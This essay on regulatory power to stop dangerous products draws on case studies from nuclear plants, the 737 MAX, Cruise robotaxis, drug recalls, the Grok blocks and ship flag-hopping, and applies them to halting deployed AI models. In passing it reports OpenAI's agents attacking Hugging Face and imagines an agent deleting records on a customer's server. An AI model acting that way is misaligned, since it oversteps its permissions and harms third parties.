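In early 2001, inspectors at another plant found dangerous cracks in the metal tubes that carry control rods through the lid of the reactor vessel. Reactor coolant contains boric acid, which can leak through such cracks and corrode the steel. In August the NRC asked the operators of similar reactors for information, and wanted the most vulnerable plants inspected by the end of the year. FirstEnergy, which ran Davis-Besse, wanted to delay its inspection until the refuelling shutdown in spring 2002.

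In November, NRC staff drafted an order requiring the reactor to shut down by 31 December. After negotiations, they accepted an offer to shut it down on 16 February, 47 days after that deadline. In return, FirstEnergy agreed to precautions, including running the reactor at a slightly lower temperature.

In March 2002, workers found that acid had eaten a football-sized hole through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid. Only a stainless-steel lining about three-eighths of an inch thick was holding back the high-pressure coolant. If the lining had burst, the plant's emergency systems would have had to keep the core from overheating.

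The NRC's inspector general investigated the delay and reported in December 2002 that a wish to reduce the cost to FirstEnergy had largely driven the decision. He also found that the NRC seemed to have informally adopted an unreasonably high standard, requiring absolute proof of a safety problem before it would shut down a plant. The law set a much lower standard, allowing officials to act if they no longer had reasonable assurance that the plant was safe.

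The NRC's chairman, Richard Meserve, rejected the criticism and said his staff had decided on safety grounds. The staff had some basis for thinking that another seven weeks would add little risk, since they were considering cracked tubes and didn't know about the hole. But a regulator that waits for proof will nearly always act too late when the danger is inside a sealed vessel. By the break-even calculation, proof is also far too strict a standard when the possible harm is severe.

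Congress's auditors added another explanation in 2004. The NRC had no guidance on how to decide whether a plant should shut down, so its staff had used guidance written for judging requests to change a plant's licence. An AI regulator could make the same mistake if its staff had detailed procedures for reviewing new models but none for stopping a model already in use.

The NRC also lacked important facts. FirstEnergy had photographs from 2000 that showed rust-coloured deposits running down the lid, but it told the NRC that its past inspections had been adequate. In 2006 the company admitted that employees had knowingly misled the regulator and agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution. The NRC staff might have issued their order if FirstEnergy had answered accurately in autumn 2001. But they had thought the evidence was strong enough to draft it even without the photographs, so the deception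 explains only part of the delay.

The reactor stayed shut for two years. Stopping it earlier probably wouldn't have shortened the shutdown much, because the corrosion had been developing for years, but it would have ended the risk of an accident sooner.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can ground aircraft in an emergency without giving notice or holding a hearing. It had this power throughout the 737 MAX crisis, when two crashes less than five months apart killed 346 people.

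The first was Lion Air flight 610, which crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018. A faulty sensor wrongly indicated that the plane's nose was too high, and software called MCAS, which relied on that one sensor, repeatedly pushed the nose down. On 7 November the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions to the flight manual on how pilots should respond to such a fault. It let the planes keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software.

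In an analysis dated 3 December, FAA engineers estimated that leaving the software unchanged would lead to about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. They assumed that 99 out of 100 crews would handle the fault correctly. The House transportation committee made the estimate public a year later and criticized the FAA for not grounding the plane.

The estimate is less damning than it sounds. It covered a future fleet of about 4,800 planes over several decades, which works out to one crash every two or three years. Fewer than 400 were in service at the time, so the immediate risk looked much smaller. The estimate also assumed that nobody would fix the software, but Boeing was already working on a fix.

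But the analysis depended heavily on how pilots would react, and the FAA had little evidence about that. Two alarms and a nose that kept dropping were harder to deal with than the calculation implied. If the FAA had assumed that only 95 out of 100 crews would cope, the same method would have predicted about five times as many crashes. The FAA could have grounded the plane until it had tested crews in simulators. The tests would have taken weeks, whereas new software needed months.

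Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019. Regulators then acted in this order:

| Date | Decision |
|---|---|
| 11 March | China grounds the plane, citing similarities between the crashes |
| 12 March | The European Union's aviation agency grounds it; the FAA says it has no basis for doing so |
| 13 March | Canada grounds it, followed by the United States |

The FAA said it was waiting for data. On 13 March it received better satellite tracking of the flight and evidence from the wreckage, and both pointed to a link with the Lion Air crash. China had already acted, knowing little more than that two new planes of the same type had crashed soon after take-off. Its decision turned out to be right, but China was in a trade dispute with the United States and had less to lose from harming Boeing.

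The US Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2023 that some FAA engineers in Seattle had wanted to ground the plane sooner. They recommended doing so after the second crash because the two crashes were similar. One engineer roughly estimated a 25% chance of another accident within 60 days, but managers never reviewed the estimate because it lacked detailed flight data.

If that estimate was right, the chance of a crash during the three days of waiting was about 1.4%, or about two expected deaths with 150 people on a plane. The decision in late 2018 to keep the planes flying did far more harm, though the three days in March received more attention. In late 2018, the FAA knew roughly what had caused the first crash and relied on pilots to manage the problem. Four months later, it was arguing about whether the two crashes had the same cause.

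The FAA lifted its order in November 2020, after 20 months. It required airlines and Boeing to do the following before a plane could carry passengers again:

- Install new software that compares both of the plane's sensors, activates MCAS only once per event, and never overpowers the pilot.
- Fix a warning that should tell pilots when the sensors disagree.
- Separate some of the wiring that controls the tail.
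- Test the sensors and make a flight without passengers.
- Train pilots on the new procedures, including in a simulator.

The FAA also inspected newly built planes itself instead of leaving that to Boeing. This list is much more specific than anything Anthropic received with the June 2026 letter. It took a long time to produce, partly because investigators kept finding other faults, including some unrelated to MCAS. A regulator that re-examines a whole design after a stop may make it safer, but the developer can't predict when the stop will end.

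Other regulators decided for themselves when the plane could fly again. Europe cleared it in January 2021, but Chinese airlines didn't resume passenger flights with it until January 2023. If several countries stop a company's AI model, they could also let it resume at different times, even after the company has fixed the fault.

### Cruise's driverless cars

California's Department of Motor Vehicles can immediately suspend a company's permit to run driverless cars if it finds an unreasonable risk to the public. In August 2023 it used a milder measure against Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. After one of Cruise's cars collided with a fire engine in San Francisco, the department asked the company to halve its fleet there, and Cruise agreed.

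On 2 October, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise vehicle. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet while she was trapped underneath. She survived with severe injuries.

Cruise employees met DMV officials the next day and played a video of the crash. The DMV says it saw only the part up to the first stop, and that nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. It learned about the dragging from another agency and received the full video on 13 October. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars weren't safe for the public and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver.

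Cruise insisted that it had shown the full video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired, published its investigation in January 2024 and found some support for both accounts. Employees had meant to play the whole video without comment, but a poor internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing it properly. Nobody pointed out the dragging to them, although more than 100 employees already knew about it. The investigators blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators.

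This account weakens any claim that Cruise edited the video to deceive the DMV, but it doesn't help the company much, because a regulator shouldn't have to spot the most important fact in a video without being told. Cruise had also left the dragging out of a written report to the federal road-safety agency. It later admitted that the report was false and paid a $500,000 criminal fine.

The DMV acted 22 days after the crash, which is slow for an agency that could have acted on the first day. It didn't have the full video for the first 11 days, and it took another 11 to examine the evidence and reach a decision. Cruise's cars had no safety drivers and all ran the same software, so any of them could have done the same thing to another pedestrian.

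The case also shows the value of a second source. The DMV found out because another agency had seen the full video, and because a crash on a city street leaves witnesses and a victim. An AI agent that deletes records on a customer's server might leave neither. If the developer plays down such an incident, the regulator may never learn that it needs to decide whether to stop the deployment.

After the suspension, Cruise withdrew its driverless cars across the country within two days, recalled 950 vehicles to change their software, and lost its chief executive. Unlike Uber, which moved its test cars to Arizona in 2016, Cruise didn't look for a state with looser rules. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, before Cruise had regained its driverless permits in California. Cruise was already losing heavily, so the suspension may only have hastened that decision.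 But the DMV had set no end date for the suspension, and Cruise couldn't wait indefinitely while spending hundreds of millions of dollars a quarter.

In April 2025 the DMV proposed rules that would let it restrict a company's fleet size, operating area or hours without suspending the permit. In 2023 it had asked Cruise to reduce its fleet, and Cruise agreed. Under the proposed rules, it could impose such a cut on a company that refused.

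### Faster stops since 2024

The FAA has acted much faster since the 737 MAX crashes. In January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight, and the agency grounded 171 similar planes the next day. In November 2025, an engine and the structure holding it came off a UPS MD-11 cargo plane during take-off from Louisville. The FAA grounded all MD-11s four days later. UPS and FedEx had parked theirs the day before, on Boeing's advice.

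| Case | Interval before the stop | Main reason for the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Imminent danger in a mine | None once the inspector makes the finding | None |
| Davis-Besse | 47 days after the NRC's deadline | Officials wanted proof and considered the cost |
| 737 MAX | 135 days after the first crash, 3 after the second | Officials relied on pilots, then waited for data |
| Cruise | 22 days after the crash | Officials lacked the full facts for half that time |
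| 737 MAX 9 | 1 day | None |
| MD-11 | 4 days | Little |

The FAA may have learned from its earlier mistake, but these decisions were also easier. Anyone could see that a panel or an engine had come off, and mechanics could inspect the same part on every other plane. The MD-11 was also an old cargo plane with few operators, so grounding it disrupted far fewer people than grounding Boeing's best-selling passenger jet would have. Officials could return the 737 MAX 9s to service one at a time as each passed inspection. A regulator could not do this with a hosted AI model, because every user reaches the same weights and any fault is present in every copy.

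Regulators that must hold a hearing before acting are far slower. In 2022, California's DMV accused Tesla of misleading customers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving", and sought to suspend its licences to make and sell cars in the state. A judge heard the case in July 2025. That December the department adopted a decision against Tesla but gave it time to change its marketing, and in February 2026 it dropped the suspension because Tesla had done so. The procedure gave Tesla a full chance to defend itself and closed no factory or showroom, but it took more than three years, during which Tesla kept selling the cars under the disputed names.

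## Who acts when the overseer cannot

Most of the regulators in those cases could have stopped the danger but were slow to do it. The substitution claim is that when a body can't stop a danger at all, someone else will.

### What would count as evidence

A case supports the claim only if the responsible regulator lacked the power to stop the product, someone else then decided to stop it, and they did so because the regulator could not. The last condition is the hardest to establish, because a dangerous product attracts politicians and reporters whatever powers the regulator has.

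An outside body that steps in when the responsible regulator can't act might have done so even if the regulator could. A government that routinely blocks pornography, for example, would probably block a chatbot that produces it, whoever regulated the chatbot at home. Researchers can test for this by comparing how often outsiders step in for products that a regulator can stop and for similar ones that it can't. If the rates are equal, the missing power isn't the reason.

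Foreign regulators grounded the 737 MAX before the FAA did, but the FAA had the power to ground it and chose to wait, so this is not a case of an overseer that could not act.

The claim also predicts that somebody will act, but often nobody does. In the 506 incidents where Perez found that legal authority was missing, nobody else supplied it. One example is COMPAS, a program that American courts used in bail and sentencing decisions to score how likely a defendant was to reoffend. Critics documented that it was inaccurate and racially skewed. Wisconsin's highest court let judges keep using it with some cautions, and nobody else halted it.

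Perez's data contain only one case in which a platform or cloud company stopped a system that no law could have compelled it to stop. This count understates how often companies act in the overseer's place, because his coders normally classified a stop as available if it happened.

### Indonesia and Malaysia block Grok

In January 2026, people were using Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, to make sexualised images of real women and children without their consent. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, and Malaysia did so the next day. *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds* (Ng and Tarigan, 2026) reports that they were the first countries to block it.

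Malaysia's communications regulator acted after X Corp., which runs the social network X, sent it two replies, on 7 and 9 January. The trade publication Marketing-Interactive reports that the regulator rejected both because they relied on users to report bad images and did not address the tool's design. China Daily's *Musk's Grok AI blocked in Indonesia, Malaysia over sexual images* (2026) reports that Indonesia's ministry imposed its block and asked X to explain itself immediately.

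American regulators were closer to xAI but had less direct powers, and none of those powers was designed for taking a chatbot offline. The nearest federal law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, requires platforms to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. It covers one image at a time and leaves the tool running. Platforms had until May 2026 to set up the removal process.

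The European Commission couldn't yet restrict general-purpose models under the AI Act, because that power only began in August 2026. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, could investigate X and ask a court to make internet providers block a service, but it couldn't order a block itself. *Malaysia and Indonesia block Grok over images* (Watkins, 2026) reports that officials in other countries called for bans. Some regulators opened inquiries.

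These gaps probably do not explain the blocks. Indonesia and Malaysia were protecting their own residents with powers they already had, and both had blocked pornographic websites for years. They also acted amid a public outcry. Experts said in *Malaysia and Indonesia move to ban Musk's Grok AI* (Ang, 2026) that government action was probably inevitable once such images became so easy to make.

Malaysia and Indonesia might not have needed to block Grok if an American regulator had ordered xAI to disable the image function a week earlier. But xAI could have done that without an order, and it had done little, according to Berry (2026), *Malaysia, Indonesia block Grok AI bot over explicit images*. The case is better evidence that governments use the powers they have than that they step in when another body can't act.

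Both countries restored access within about three weeks. Malaysia had said the block would last until effective safeguards were in place, and lifted it after nearly two weeks. Indonesia followed after X Corp. submitted a written commitment with specific steps to prevent abuse, according to the regional news site APSN (2026). A ministry official, Alexander Sabar, called the commitment "the basis for evaluation, not the end of the supervision process".

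American states have also offered to step in where the federal government hasn't. In the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), the lead sponsors of three state laws called recent misbehaviour by AI agents "a warning shot to us all". But state AI laws, like federal law, don't let officials interrupt a running system. A state would need to pass something like Governor Newsom's proposal to give them that power.

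### The AstraZeneca monitoring board

A body that can only give advice can take its concern to someone more powerful, as happened in March 2021 during the US trial of AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine.

A data and safety monitoring board is a group of independent experts who review a clinical trial's results while the trial is running. The company and the doctors usually don't know which patients received the real treatment, but the board can find out. If one group of patients is doing much worse, or the benefit is already clear, the board can recommend that the company change or stop the trial, but the company makes the decision.

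Companies usually follow this advice because a company that hasn't seen the results has little basis for arguing that the board is wrong. Hospital ethics committees can withdraw their permission for the trial. The FDA can suspend a trial immediately with a "clinical hold", which officials can order by telephone. The agency had kept this same trial on hold for about six weeks in autumn 2020, after a volunteer in Britain fell ill.

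On 22 March 2021, AstraZeneca announced that its COVID-19 vaccine was 79% effective against symptomatic illness in a trial with more than 32,000 volunteers. Later that day, according to Live Science's *AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine data may be outdated, US safety board says*, a US safety board warned the company and two federal bodies, including the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), that AstraZeneca might have used outdated data. NIAID made the concern public shortly after midnight.

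The board's letter put the efficacy at 69% to 74%, according to ContagionLive's *NIAID, Review Board Challenges New AstraZeneca COVID-19 Vaccine Data* (2021). AstraZeneca agreed to work with the board and two days later announced an updated figure of 76%. The final published result was 74%.

The board probably involved NIAID because it couldn't order AstraZeneca to correct its announcement. But NIAID was hardly an outsider, since WKAR's *AstraZeneca COVID-19 Vaccine Trial Data Questioned By Safety Board* (2021) describes the board as an independent group within that agency.

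Nobody stopped a product, either. The vaccine wasn't yet authorised in the United States, and the FDA kept full power over whether it would be, as the NIAID statement in Nordic Life Science's *NIAID statement on AZD1222 US Phase III trial data* noted. The case therefore supports the narrower claim that advisers who can't correct a company may get someone else to put pressure on it.

Publicity worked quickly, but people learned that experts distrusted the figure before they learned the right one. Several European countries had just paused the vaccine over reports of blood clots, so its reputation was already fragile. CIDRAP's *Officials reexamining AstraZeneca COVID vaccine data* reports that Anthony Fauci, NIAID's director, said it was still likely a very good vaccine.

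If an AI company ignores its internal advisers, such as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, no regulator can halt the model the way one can halt a clinical trial.

### AI employees appeal to the government

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, employees of several AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that AI which automates AI research might advance faster than people can understand or control it. They argued that companies and countries were under too much competitive pressure to slow down alone, and that "the world lacks the technical and governance tools" to slow the whole field. The blogger thezvi reproduces the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

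The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they did not ask for a stop or a pause.

Perez reports 1,293 signatories, while the programmer Simon Willison (2026) found 1,324 in early August. A copy of the list from the first day, saved in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), had 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Almost a quarter of the early signatories kept their names off a statement that several of their bosses had signed. Some may have feared for their jobs, though people also have other reasons to avoid publicity.

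The statement shows that many people in the industry see a gap, but it isn't an example of substitution, because the signatories didn't stop anything. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed it, so it wasn't simply a case of staff bypassing their managers.

Critics quickly objected that the industry was asking Washington to stop work it could stop itself, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026). The objection is reasonable against a chief executive, but less so against a researcher who can't halt a training run. OpenAI's pauses that summer showed that a company can stop for weeks without waiting for its rivals. They didn't show whether it could sustain a year-long stop, which is the kind of slowdown the statement was mainly about.

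A week later, Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, endorsed the statement and called for "clear, mandatory rules of the road" (Gottheimer (2026), in *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*). In September, Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies and coordinating checks on new capabilities. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the proposal the same day. Perez points out that these plans concern the pace of development and don't settle who can stop a system already running.

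A whistleblower channel suits an employee who knows of a particular danger. California's transparency law for large AI developers protects staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. They can report it to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with the power to investigate. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it.

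This could give officials evidence that a company would rather withhold. More than 100 Cruise employees knew that one of the company's cars had dragged a pedestrian, and any of them could have told the regulator, which would have been a better way to pass on that fact than an open letter.

But a report helps stop a model only if it reaches someone who can act. California's attorney general can seek fines under the law but can't use it to order a model offline. In the European Union, staff can report to the Commission's AI Office, and the Commission can restrict the model, so they don't need to find someone else who can act.

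### Drug recalls without a recall power

Medicines offer the best counter-evidence, because if others regularly took over when an overseer lacked a power, it should happen with drug recalls. The FDA can order recalls of food, medical devices, tobacco and cosmetics, but for most drugs it can only request them, as FDA's *Understanding Drug Recalls with Dr. Ileana Elder* explains. The main exception is controlled substances that could cause serious harm or death.

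| Product | Can the FDA order a recall? | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | Yes, since 1990 | 3,934 recalls in fiscal 2020–24, none ordered |
| Food | Yes, since 2011 | One order, in 2018 |
| Most medicines | No | 321 drug recall events in 2025, covering 755 products |

The device figures come from GAO's *Medical Device Recalls* (2025). Manufacturers found the problem themselves in 96% of those recalls, and the FDA formally requested only one. It has used its power to order a device recall four times, most recently in 1992. The drug figures, from FDA's *Office of Compliance 2025 Annual Report* (2026), don't show how many companies refused a request.

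The aftermath of a 2012 outbreak gives a rough estimate of how often companies refuse to recall drugs. Contaminated injections from a Massachusetts pharmacy sickened more than 778 people, 76 of whom died, and the FDA then inspected similar producers across the country. *Despite Deadly Outbreak, FDA Cannot Recall Drugs* (Sorscher, 2017) counts about 100 drug recalls after these inspections and at least five producers that resisted, or about one refusal for every twenty recalls. These companies had unusually poor safety records. Sorscher was arguing for a recall power and so had reason to look for refusals, but some may still have escaped notice.

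#### What stands behind a request

The FDA can ask a court to seize a drug or forbid its maker from selling it, but this can be slow. FDA inspectors visited Qualgen, a drug producer in Oklahoma, five times between 2015 and 2022 and found many of the same violations again before a court-approved settlement barred it from distributing substandard drugs. According to the FDA's *Office of Compliance Annual Report Fiscal Year 2023* (2024), the agency obtained only two such settlements over drug quality that year.

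The agency can act faster against foreign producers by putting them on an import alert, which helps officials stop their products at the border. It added 95 companies or facilities to these alerts in fiscal 2023.

Companies also have reason to fear lawsuits and bad publicity. A patient who is hurt after a company refuses to recall a drug can show a jury that the company ignored a warning. And most drug makers will need the FDA's approval for their next product.

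In October 2023, the FDA found unsanitary conditions and bacteria at Kilitch Healthcare's factory in India, which made eye drops for several American brands. The FDA recommended a recall on 25 October and warned the public two days later. CVS, Rite Aid and Target began removing the drops from their shelves and websites, according to Healio's *FDA urges consumers to discontinue use of 26 OTC eye drops* (2023). Kilitch didn't announce its recall until 13 November, and PBS's *Indian manufacturer recalls eyedrops previously cited in FDA warning* calls it "something of a formality".

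This is a clearer case of substitution than any of the AI examples. The FDA couldn't order the drops off the market, so retailers made the decision. This worked well because the retailers relied on the FDA's inspection and didn't need their own expertise. But other brands could stay on sale for longer. Cardinal Health, which sold the drops under the Leader name, recalled them on 3 November.

#### Companies that refuse

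The missing power does matter when a company has little reputation to lose. In May 2013, the FDA warned doctors not to use sterile drugs from NuVision, a producer in Dallas. That July the agency asked for a full recall. The company, later renamed Downing Labs, refused and didn't recall its drugs until October 2015, after half a dozen requests and warnings.

Hyland's, a better-known brand, refused in early 2017 to recall teething tablets in which the FDA had found high levels of belladonna, a poison, but agreed to a recall that April. In 2019, a Florida company refused to recall sterile drugs after reports of eye infections, and the FDA again resorted to a public warning (Citeline's *FDA Warns Consumers Not To Use Sterile Drugs Made By Pacifico National*).

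By comparison, in 2013 the FDA sent a letter under its recall power to Kasel, a maker of pet treats, which the agency regulates as food. Kasel had two business days to say whether it would recall the treats, and Food Safety Magazine reports that it complied. Such letters probably explain why Food Safety News' *Food recalls are a changing mix without being mandatory* (2021) counts three uses of the food power, although the FDA has issued only one order.

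The large gap between two days and more than two years suggests that the FDA's power to order a recall matters most for the rare company that won't cooperate. But a few chosen cases can't show how much faster companies usually comply when the FDA has that power. Having it also doesn't guarantee speed, since the FDA asked Raw Farm twice to recall its cheese and never ordered it to.

Congress has repeatedly considered closing the gap. Industry lobbyists blocked a proposal in 2012, and a House committee approved one in July 2020, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA Would Get Mandatory Recall Authority For Drugs*. *FDA's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget is Chock-Full of Legislative Proposals* (Karst, 2026) lists the 27 changes to the law that the FDA requested for fiscal 2027, and a general drug recall power isn't among them. The agency may consider its existing methods good enough, or it may expect another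 defeat.

AI developers have less reason to comply with a request to suspend a model than companies regulated by the FDA have to comply with its requests. Developers don't need a licence for their next model, and it is less clear when they would be liable for harm that users cause with their models. OpenAI did delay GPT-5.6 when officials asked, but only after the government had used export controls against Anthropic. An AI regulator without the power to stop deployments would therefore probably meet more refusals than the FDA does, at least until courts settle who is liable.

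### The costs and benefits of a substitute

A substitute overseer may have the wrong expertise or a different agenda. The Cato Institute cites reports that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The FTC is a consumer-protection agency. It intends to pursue AI companies whose models show ideological bias, and may treat that bias as a form of deception. A developer under investigation for a safety failure might reasonably worry that the FTC will use the case to influence the model's politics.

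Lack of expertise can also make the stop dangerous. In July 2013, a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil was parked on a slope above Lac-Mégantic in Quebec. The lead locomotive caught fire, and firefighters shut it down, following the railway's instructions. But no other locomotive was running to supply the air brakes, and the engineer hadn't set enough hand brakes. The train rolled into the town and exploded, killing 47 people.

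A cloud company that cuts off an AI agent could make a similar mistake if the agent is halfway through moving a hospital's records. Only the hospital or the developer may know how to leave the system in a safe state.

Substitutes also tend to use whatever tool they have, even if it restricts more than necessary. Indonesia and Malaysia cut off all uses of Grok, including harmless ones, when the problem was its images. Their bans did not stop a user in another country from making pictures of an Indonesian woman. Export controls forced Anthropic to shut out Americans as well as foreigners. Officials who get away with stretching a law once also have a precedent for doing so again, as Machiavelli warned.

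How improvised stops end is harder to judge. Malaysia and Indonesia each stated a condition for restoring Grok and then lifted their blocks, so an improvised stop doesn't always prevent a company from restoring its service. But X Corp. had to satisfy the two governments separately, and it might have faced twenty different conditions if twenty governments had blocked Grok.

A second body can act when the first misses a danger or hesitates. Suppose two regulators each have a 70% chance of stopping a dangerous model. If their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one stops it is 91%. But if each also wrongly stops 5% of safe models, together they would stop nearly 10%. A second regulator adds less protection if both rely on the same report from the developer, because they will then tend to miss the same dangers.

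People may also wait for someone else to act. In February 2026, a man fell on an escalator at a station near Boston, and his clothing caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Perez recounts that riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the stop button, which any of them could have used. He died ten days later. Regulators with overlapping powers could also wait for one another if none of them has a clear duty to act first.

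Railways let many people stop a train without causing confusion. Under a London railway's rules from 1898, drivers, guards, gatekeepers and signalmen on fog duty all carried small explosive charges to place on the track. A driver who set one off had to stop and then proceed cautiously, whoever had put it there.

An AI law could similarly let several bodies order a stop of a few days but let only one body with technical staff extend or lift it. The developer would then know whom it had to satisfy, and a hesitant regulator couldn't prevent a stop by doing nothing.

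## How developers and users avoid an overseer that can stop them

A company that changes its location, reviewer or legal category may be avoiding an overseer that could stop it. But companies also make these changes to save money, win customers or suit a new owner, and outsiders can rarely see their reasons.

### Uber's move to Arizona

In December 2016, Uber started a pilot of self-driving Volvos in San Francisco, with an employee behind each wheel. California required a permit for testing autonomous vehicles. Uber didn't apply for one, arguing that its cars weren't legally autonomous because a person had to watch over them. On 21 December, the state's DMV revoked the registrations of 16 cars. The next day, Uber trucked its cars to Arizona, according to *Uber takes self-driving cars to Arizona after California demands permit* (Somerville and Sage, 2016). Arizona required no special permit.

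Given the timing, the stop almost certainly prompted the move. Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, welcomed Uber's self-driving cars while complaining about California's bureaucracy and regulation, according to Automotive Fleet's *Uber Ends Self-Driving Pilot in San Francisco* (2016).

But Uber could have ended the stop by getting a permit. *Uber's self-driving cars get kicked out of SF, seek refuge in Arizona* (The Register, 2016) quotes the DMV's offer to help it get one "as expeditiously as possible". Uber also had a reason to choose Arizona, since it already had a partnership with the University of Arizona (Kokalitcheva, 2016, *Uber’s Self-Driving Cars Are Headed to This State*). In March 2017 it got a California permit for a small number of cars. Uber seems to have objected more to California's conditions or the delay than to the state's ability to stop it.

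On 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the driving system first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The employee behind the wheel was looking away from the road, and her phone was streaming a television show. About five months earlier, Uber had cut the number of employees in each car from two to one. The company had cameras pointed at these employees but rarely checked the recordings.

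The evidence doesn't show that the woman would have lived if Uber had stayed in California. California required trained operators, prior testing in controlled conditions and crash reports. The NTSB's account of those rules includes no requirement for a second employee, so a distracted operator could have been alone in a Californian car too. The NTSB also warned that no comprehensive study had examined whether such state rules make testing safer.

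California would have had more information than Arizona, whose officials had collected no safety information from any of the companies testing there. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that Uber's test vehicles had been in 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves between September 2016 and March 2018. Most were minor, but one car hit a post in a bicycle lane. The count starts before the move, so some may have happened elsewhere. A regulator that received crash reports might have asked Uber how it supervised its operators.

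Arizona could also stop the tests, and its governor suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash, when the company had already halted its tests everywhere. Uber had therefore moved to a state that had the power to stop it but no routine way of learning when to do so.

Cruise didn't move its cars to a more lenient state after its suspension in 2023, but one company's decision is weak evidence about what others will do. One of Cruise's cars had just badly injured a pedestrian, so other states would have had more reason to turn the company away.

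### Ships that change flag

Shipping offers thousands of moves between jurisdictions to study. Every merchant ship flies the flag of the country that registers it, and that country's law governs the ship. Owners can choose from many registries. Port inspectors can detain a foreign ship until the owner fixes dangerous faults, and can ban repeat offenders. In 2025, the European countries and Canada that coordinate their inspections under the Paris Memorandum of Understanding (Paris MoU) carried out 16,474 inspections, detained ships 688 times and issued 19 bans, according to Paris MoU's *Port State Control* (2026).

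Inspectors choose which ships to inspect partly by their flag's record. Between 2023 and 2025 they detained ships flying Norway's flag 23 times in 1,742 inspections, and ships flying Cameroon's 44 times in 138. The owner of a badly maintained ship can therefore expect fewer inspections after switching to a flag with a better record, but inspectors can still board and detain the ship under its new flag.

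In *Do Port State Control Inspections Influence Flag- and Class-hopping Phenomena in Shipping?*, Cariou and Wolff (2011) tested whether shipowners behave this way. They used six years of inspection data on 7,500 ships to estimate the chance that a ship would change its flag or its classification society, the private body that certifies its condition. Ships in relatively bad condition were more likely to change either. In their working paper, they also report that ships that had changed before were more likely to change again.

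This fits the avoidance claim but doesn't establish it. Owners often sell ships that are old and in poor repair, and a new owner may prefer a different flag. A careful registry or classification society might also have expelled the ship. To separate these explanations, a researcher would need to compare detained ships with similar ships that narrowly escaped detention, and exclude those that changed owners.

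Newer studies mostly concern sanctions, which resemble a stop order because they bar many companies from dealing with a ship. Brunila (2026), in *Flags of Deceit*, examined 797 sanctioned ships linked to Russia's oil trade and found that the median ship had flown three earlier flags. Ships tended to leave established registries such as Malta, Liberia and the Marshall Islands, and many now flew the flags of Russia, Cameroon or Sierra Leone. Panama, a classic open registry, also gained many ships. The data list each ship's past flags without dates or order, so they can't show which changes came after the sanctions.

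Lloyd's List (2025), a shipping newspaper, found that 78 of the 218 cargo ships sanctioned so far that year had already changed flag, after an average of 45 days, compared with 85 days for ships sanctioned in 2024. Some of this apparent acceleration may arise because the year was unfinished. A ship sanctioned 60 days before the count could enter the average only if it had changed flag within 60 days, so the average left out slower ships that would change flag later.

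The owners didn't always change flags by choice. Some major registries removed sanctioned ships or refused to accept them at the request of the governments that imposed the sanctions, according to the legal article *From Flags of Convenience to Flags of Deceit*. So a flag change after a sanction can mean the sanction worked as intended, at least until the ship found a less careful registry.

Detaining ships doesn't always make their owners rush to leave a registry. When Chinese ports were detaining many ships registered in Panama, Lloyd's List reported in *No mass exodus from Panama registry yet despite China’s inspection storm* that departures had been falling for months before a recent rise. It was unclear whether the detentions had caused the rise. Changing flag usually takes one to four weeks, so some owners may not have had time to react.

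Some ships avoid the inspectors' power entirely by never entering a member's port. The Paris MoU's leaders warn that substandard ships pass along members' coasts without stopping at a port. This is a more serious gap than changing flags, but the owner loses all trade through those ports.

Two features of shipping law limit what owners gain by changing a ship's flag. Each large ship has a permanent identification number, so authorities can still trace its history after the change. And if an owner claims a flag that no country has granted the ship, the ship is legally stateless, and any country may enforce its own laws against it.

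### Banks that change supervisor

American banks can choose their supervisor by choosing their charter. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a federal agency, supervises banks with a national charter. A bank with a state charter is supervised by its state's banking department and by either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. Supervisors rate every bank from 1 (no concerns) to 5 (immediate concern). A rating of 3 or worse brings more inspections and may lead to orders restricting the bank. The OCC and most state departments are funded partly or wholly by fees from the banks they supervise, so they lose money when a bank switches to another supervisor.

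Rezende (2014), in *The Effects of Bank Charter Switching on Supervisory Ratings*, studied inspections from 1993 to 2012 at banks with $20 million to $500 million in assets. Among national banks rated 3, about two thirds of those that switched to a state charter got a better rating at the next inspection, compared with about a third of those that stayed. But supervisors are supposed to turn away troubled banks, so the switchers may already have been healthier than those that stayed.

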